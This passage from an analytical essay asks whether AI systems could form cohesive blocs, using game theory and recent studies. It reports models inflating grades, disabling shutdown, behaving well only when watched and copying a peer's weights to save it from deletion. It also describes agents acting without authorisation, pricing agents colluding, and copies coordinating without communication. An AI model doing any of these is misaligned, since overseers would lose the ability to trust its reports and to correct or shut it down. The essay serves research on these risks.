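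A fringe also weakens loyalty over time. In a model by Ivaldi and colleagues, an outsider enters each round with probability μ and sells at cost, which wipes out that round's gains. Two equal members then need a discount factor of at least 1 / (2 − μ) to sustain a deal. The minimum is 0.5 without entry, 0.67 when μ is 50 per cent and 0.91 when μ is 90 per cent, and no deal is sustainable as μ approaches 100 per cent.

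For routine work that open models already do well, μ is close to 100 per cent, so a bloc would have almost no hold over its customers. For the newest abilities, which open models can't yet match, μ is close to zero. A bloc of leaders could therefore control only the most advanced work, and it couldn't control any of that work for long while open release continues.

People can also use open models to check what the leading systems do. A weaker model will miss some things, but it can still notice a falsified report or a file that has moved.

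### Copies that may not bargain at all

All these models assume that the members have separate goals and that their shares add up. Both assumptions can fail for AI systems.

Adding up shares is misleading when only one system can do a task. In the group whose leader has a share of 45, no system appears to have a veto, because the other four hold 55 between them. But if the task needs an ability that only the leader has, the other four cannot do it together, and the leader has a veto whatever its share. Conversely, a system can lose its share without making any decision if its lab's cloud provider switches off the lab's chips.

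The assumption that agents have separate goals is more doubtful. Suppose the leader's 28 per cent share consists of 1,000 copies of one model. If each copy bargained for itself, it would have a share of 0.028 per cent and would need a discount factor of 0.9997 to stay loyal. If all the copies always acted alike, they would count as one member and need a discount factor of only 0.72. The bloc's stability therefore depends far more on whether the copies act as one than on whether the leader's share is 28 or 45 per cent.

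Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, describe the cases in between. Each pair of agents has a similarity b, the chance that when one agent changes its strategy, the other changes in the same way. When b is 0, the agents decide independently and the usual theory applies; when b is 1, they are in effect exact copies and must settle on whatever common strategy is best for all of them. In their model, any b above one half is enough to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

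Similarity protects large groups less reliably than small ones. Kundu and colleagues prove that at a stable outcome in a group of n members, each member's payoff falls short of its payoff at the best common outcome by at most 1 − b^(n − 1) of the range between its best and worst payoffs. When b is 0.9, this limit is 10 per cent for a pair and 34 per cent for a group of five.

The same idea changes the loyalty condition. Suppose that when one member cheats, all the others cheat at the same moment with probability b, in which case nobody gains. Cheating then pays off only 1 − b of the time, and a member stays loyal if

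δ ≥ 1 − s / (1 − b)

To stay loyal, a member with a 10 per cent share needs a patience of at least 0.90 when b is 0, 0.80 when b is 0.5 and 0.50 when b is 0.8. When b is 0.9 or higher, it stays loyal however impatient it is. Small members are therefore the most likely to defect in a bloc of strangers, but not necessarily in a bloc of near copies.

This works only if agents treat their own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, an approach called evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent ignores the correlation because its choice doesn't cause the other's, and so it defects even against an exact copy. Kundu and colleagues quote an Anthropic evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to favour the evidential view. If that continues, stronger models could find it easier to cooperate with similar systems without communicating.

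### Cooperation between copies and across labs

Kundu and colleagues also tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Each model was told how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and made each decision ten times. When told nothing about similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six of the nine models, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, went from always defecting at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent. Most of the switch had happened by somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but never at 100 per cent. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

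The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and rarely the welfare of both players. They cooperated out of self-interest rather than loyalty, because they expected a similar player to do the same. Cooperation also fell sharply in a game with more than two players, so these results are weak evidence that a bloc of five would hold together.

The more revealing test of cooperation across labs used similarity scores calculated from the models' real answers. Five models from four labs answered questions about morals, personality, decision theory and expert knowledge, then played each other knowing only their similarity score. When the scores came from the moral or personality questions, the models earned about 72 per cent of the best possible joint payoff. They defected almost every time when the scores came from the expert-knowledge exam, on which their answers differed widely.

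Models from different labs can therefore cooperate if they judge themselves to be alike, but they often overestimate their similarity. When Kundu and colleagues let the models judge their similarity from each other's reasoning, most rated themselves highly similar to models that had answered quite differently. Only two of the five identified a score based on coin tosses or dice as meaningless. A forged similarity score might bring such agents together if it was high or drive them apart if it was low.

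The experiment compared stated scores and did not compare true copies with models from other labs. Kundu and colleagues cite another study in which agents cooperated because they expected the other player to reach the same conclusion, not because it was the same model. That finding suggests that shared reasoning matters more than a shared maker.

Copies of one model can also cooperate within a bloc or cheat on it, depending on what their users ask for. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), two language models followed instructions to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for a repeated dilemma. Neutral and cooperative strategies cooperated with themselves in almost every round. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated 12 per cent less than the neutral strategies they faced.

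### Price collusion among language-model agents

Markets are a good place to look for AI blocs because a successful bloc changes the price. Economists showed in 2020 that simple learning algorithms that compete repeatedly can settle on prices above the competitive level. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues were the first to test language models in the same role, without instructing them to collude.

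Such agents also do not need to talk to each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran competing firms that sold several goods over many rounds. The firms could remember earlier rounds but not send messages, yet they divided the markets so that each specialised.

Most of these experiments use identical or nearly identical agents, so they overstate how cohesive a bloc would be. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models agents that differ in patience and in what they know about rivals' past prices. It shows that differences in patience undermine collusion, because the least patient agent gains most from cheating. For example, a bloc of four equal members holds only if each has a discount factor of at least 0.75, so it would fail if three had 0.9 and one had 0.7. A bloc that spans several labs, with different models and instructions,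 should have more impatient members than a group of copies does.

### Models that protect other models

Cooperation for profit is different from protecting another system at the expense of the user. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model had a routine job that would lead to the shutdown or deletion of a second AI agent, such as grading that agent's work against a pass mark or clearing a server that held its weights. Nobody asked the model to protect the other agent, and it learned only how the two had worked together in the past.

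All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. They inflated its grades, changed settings to disable the shutdown, behaved properly only when they thought someone was watching, or copied its weights to another server. They did this even for agents that had been uncooperative, but more often for cooperative ones, with rates of up to 99 per cent.

Potter and colleagues suggested that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity", Fortune reported in April. Solidarity would hold a bloc together against humans, while a general aversion to harm would protect humans too.

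A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, favours the second explanation. It repeated the main tests on five of the models and mostly found the same pattern, although Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. The models still disobeyed their users, but not out of special loyalty to other AI systems.

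The replication also found that larger models in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family generally protected their peers less than smaller ones did. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective and made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. When Kimi K2.5 broke the rules, its reasoning almost always showed that it knew it was.

The replication links its results to a real incident in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face. The agents had built a message board without permission and taken unauthorised actions to help one another. This group was closer to a bloc than anything in the experiments, and its agents all came from one lab, where shared training should make cooperation easiest. One incident can't show that such a group would survive a real conflict of interest among its members.

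### Traits that pass through distillation

Shared dispositions could also spread beyond one lab if trailing labs train their models on the outputs of a leader's model. In April 2026, Cloud and colleagues published evidence in *Nature* that language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats the experiment with small models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral.

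The researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, for instance, and have it continue sequences of numbers or chess moves. They remove any output that refers to the trait and train a student on the rest. A control student trains on outputs the same model produced without the instruction, so any extra fondness for owls in the first student must have come through data that seems unrelated to owls.

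A lab that filters a teacher model's outputs for unwanted content might still pass some of the teacher's preferences on to its own model. So if several labs distilled from one leader, their systems could share dispositions that none of the labs chose. In the voting model, these systems would count as separate members with separate goals, but in practice their b might be high.

In the experiment, the student starts from the same base model as the teacher. Moonshot and DeepSeek build their own base models, so hidden signals from Claude or GPT may not affect theirs in the same way. Open-weight models are closer to the experimental conditions, because anyone can start from the published weights and train on the original's outputs. The systems most likely to share hidden traits may therefore be the many private descendants of one open model. These have no common owner, and each is counted as a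 separate, negligible member in the capability shares.
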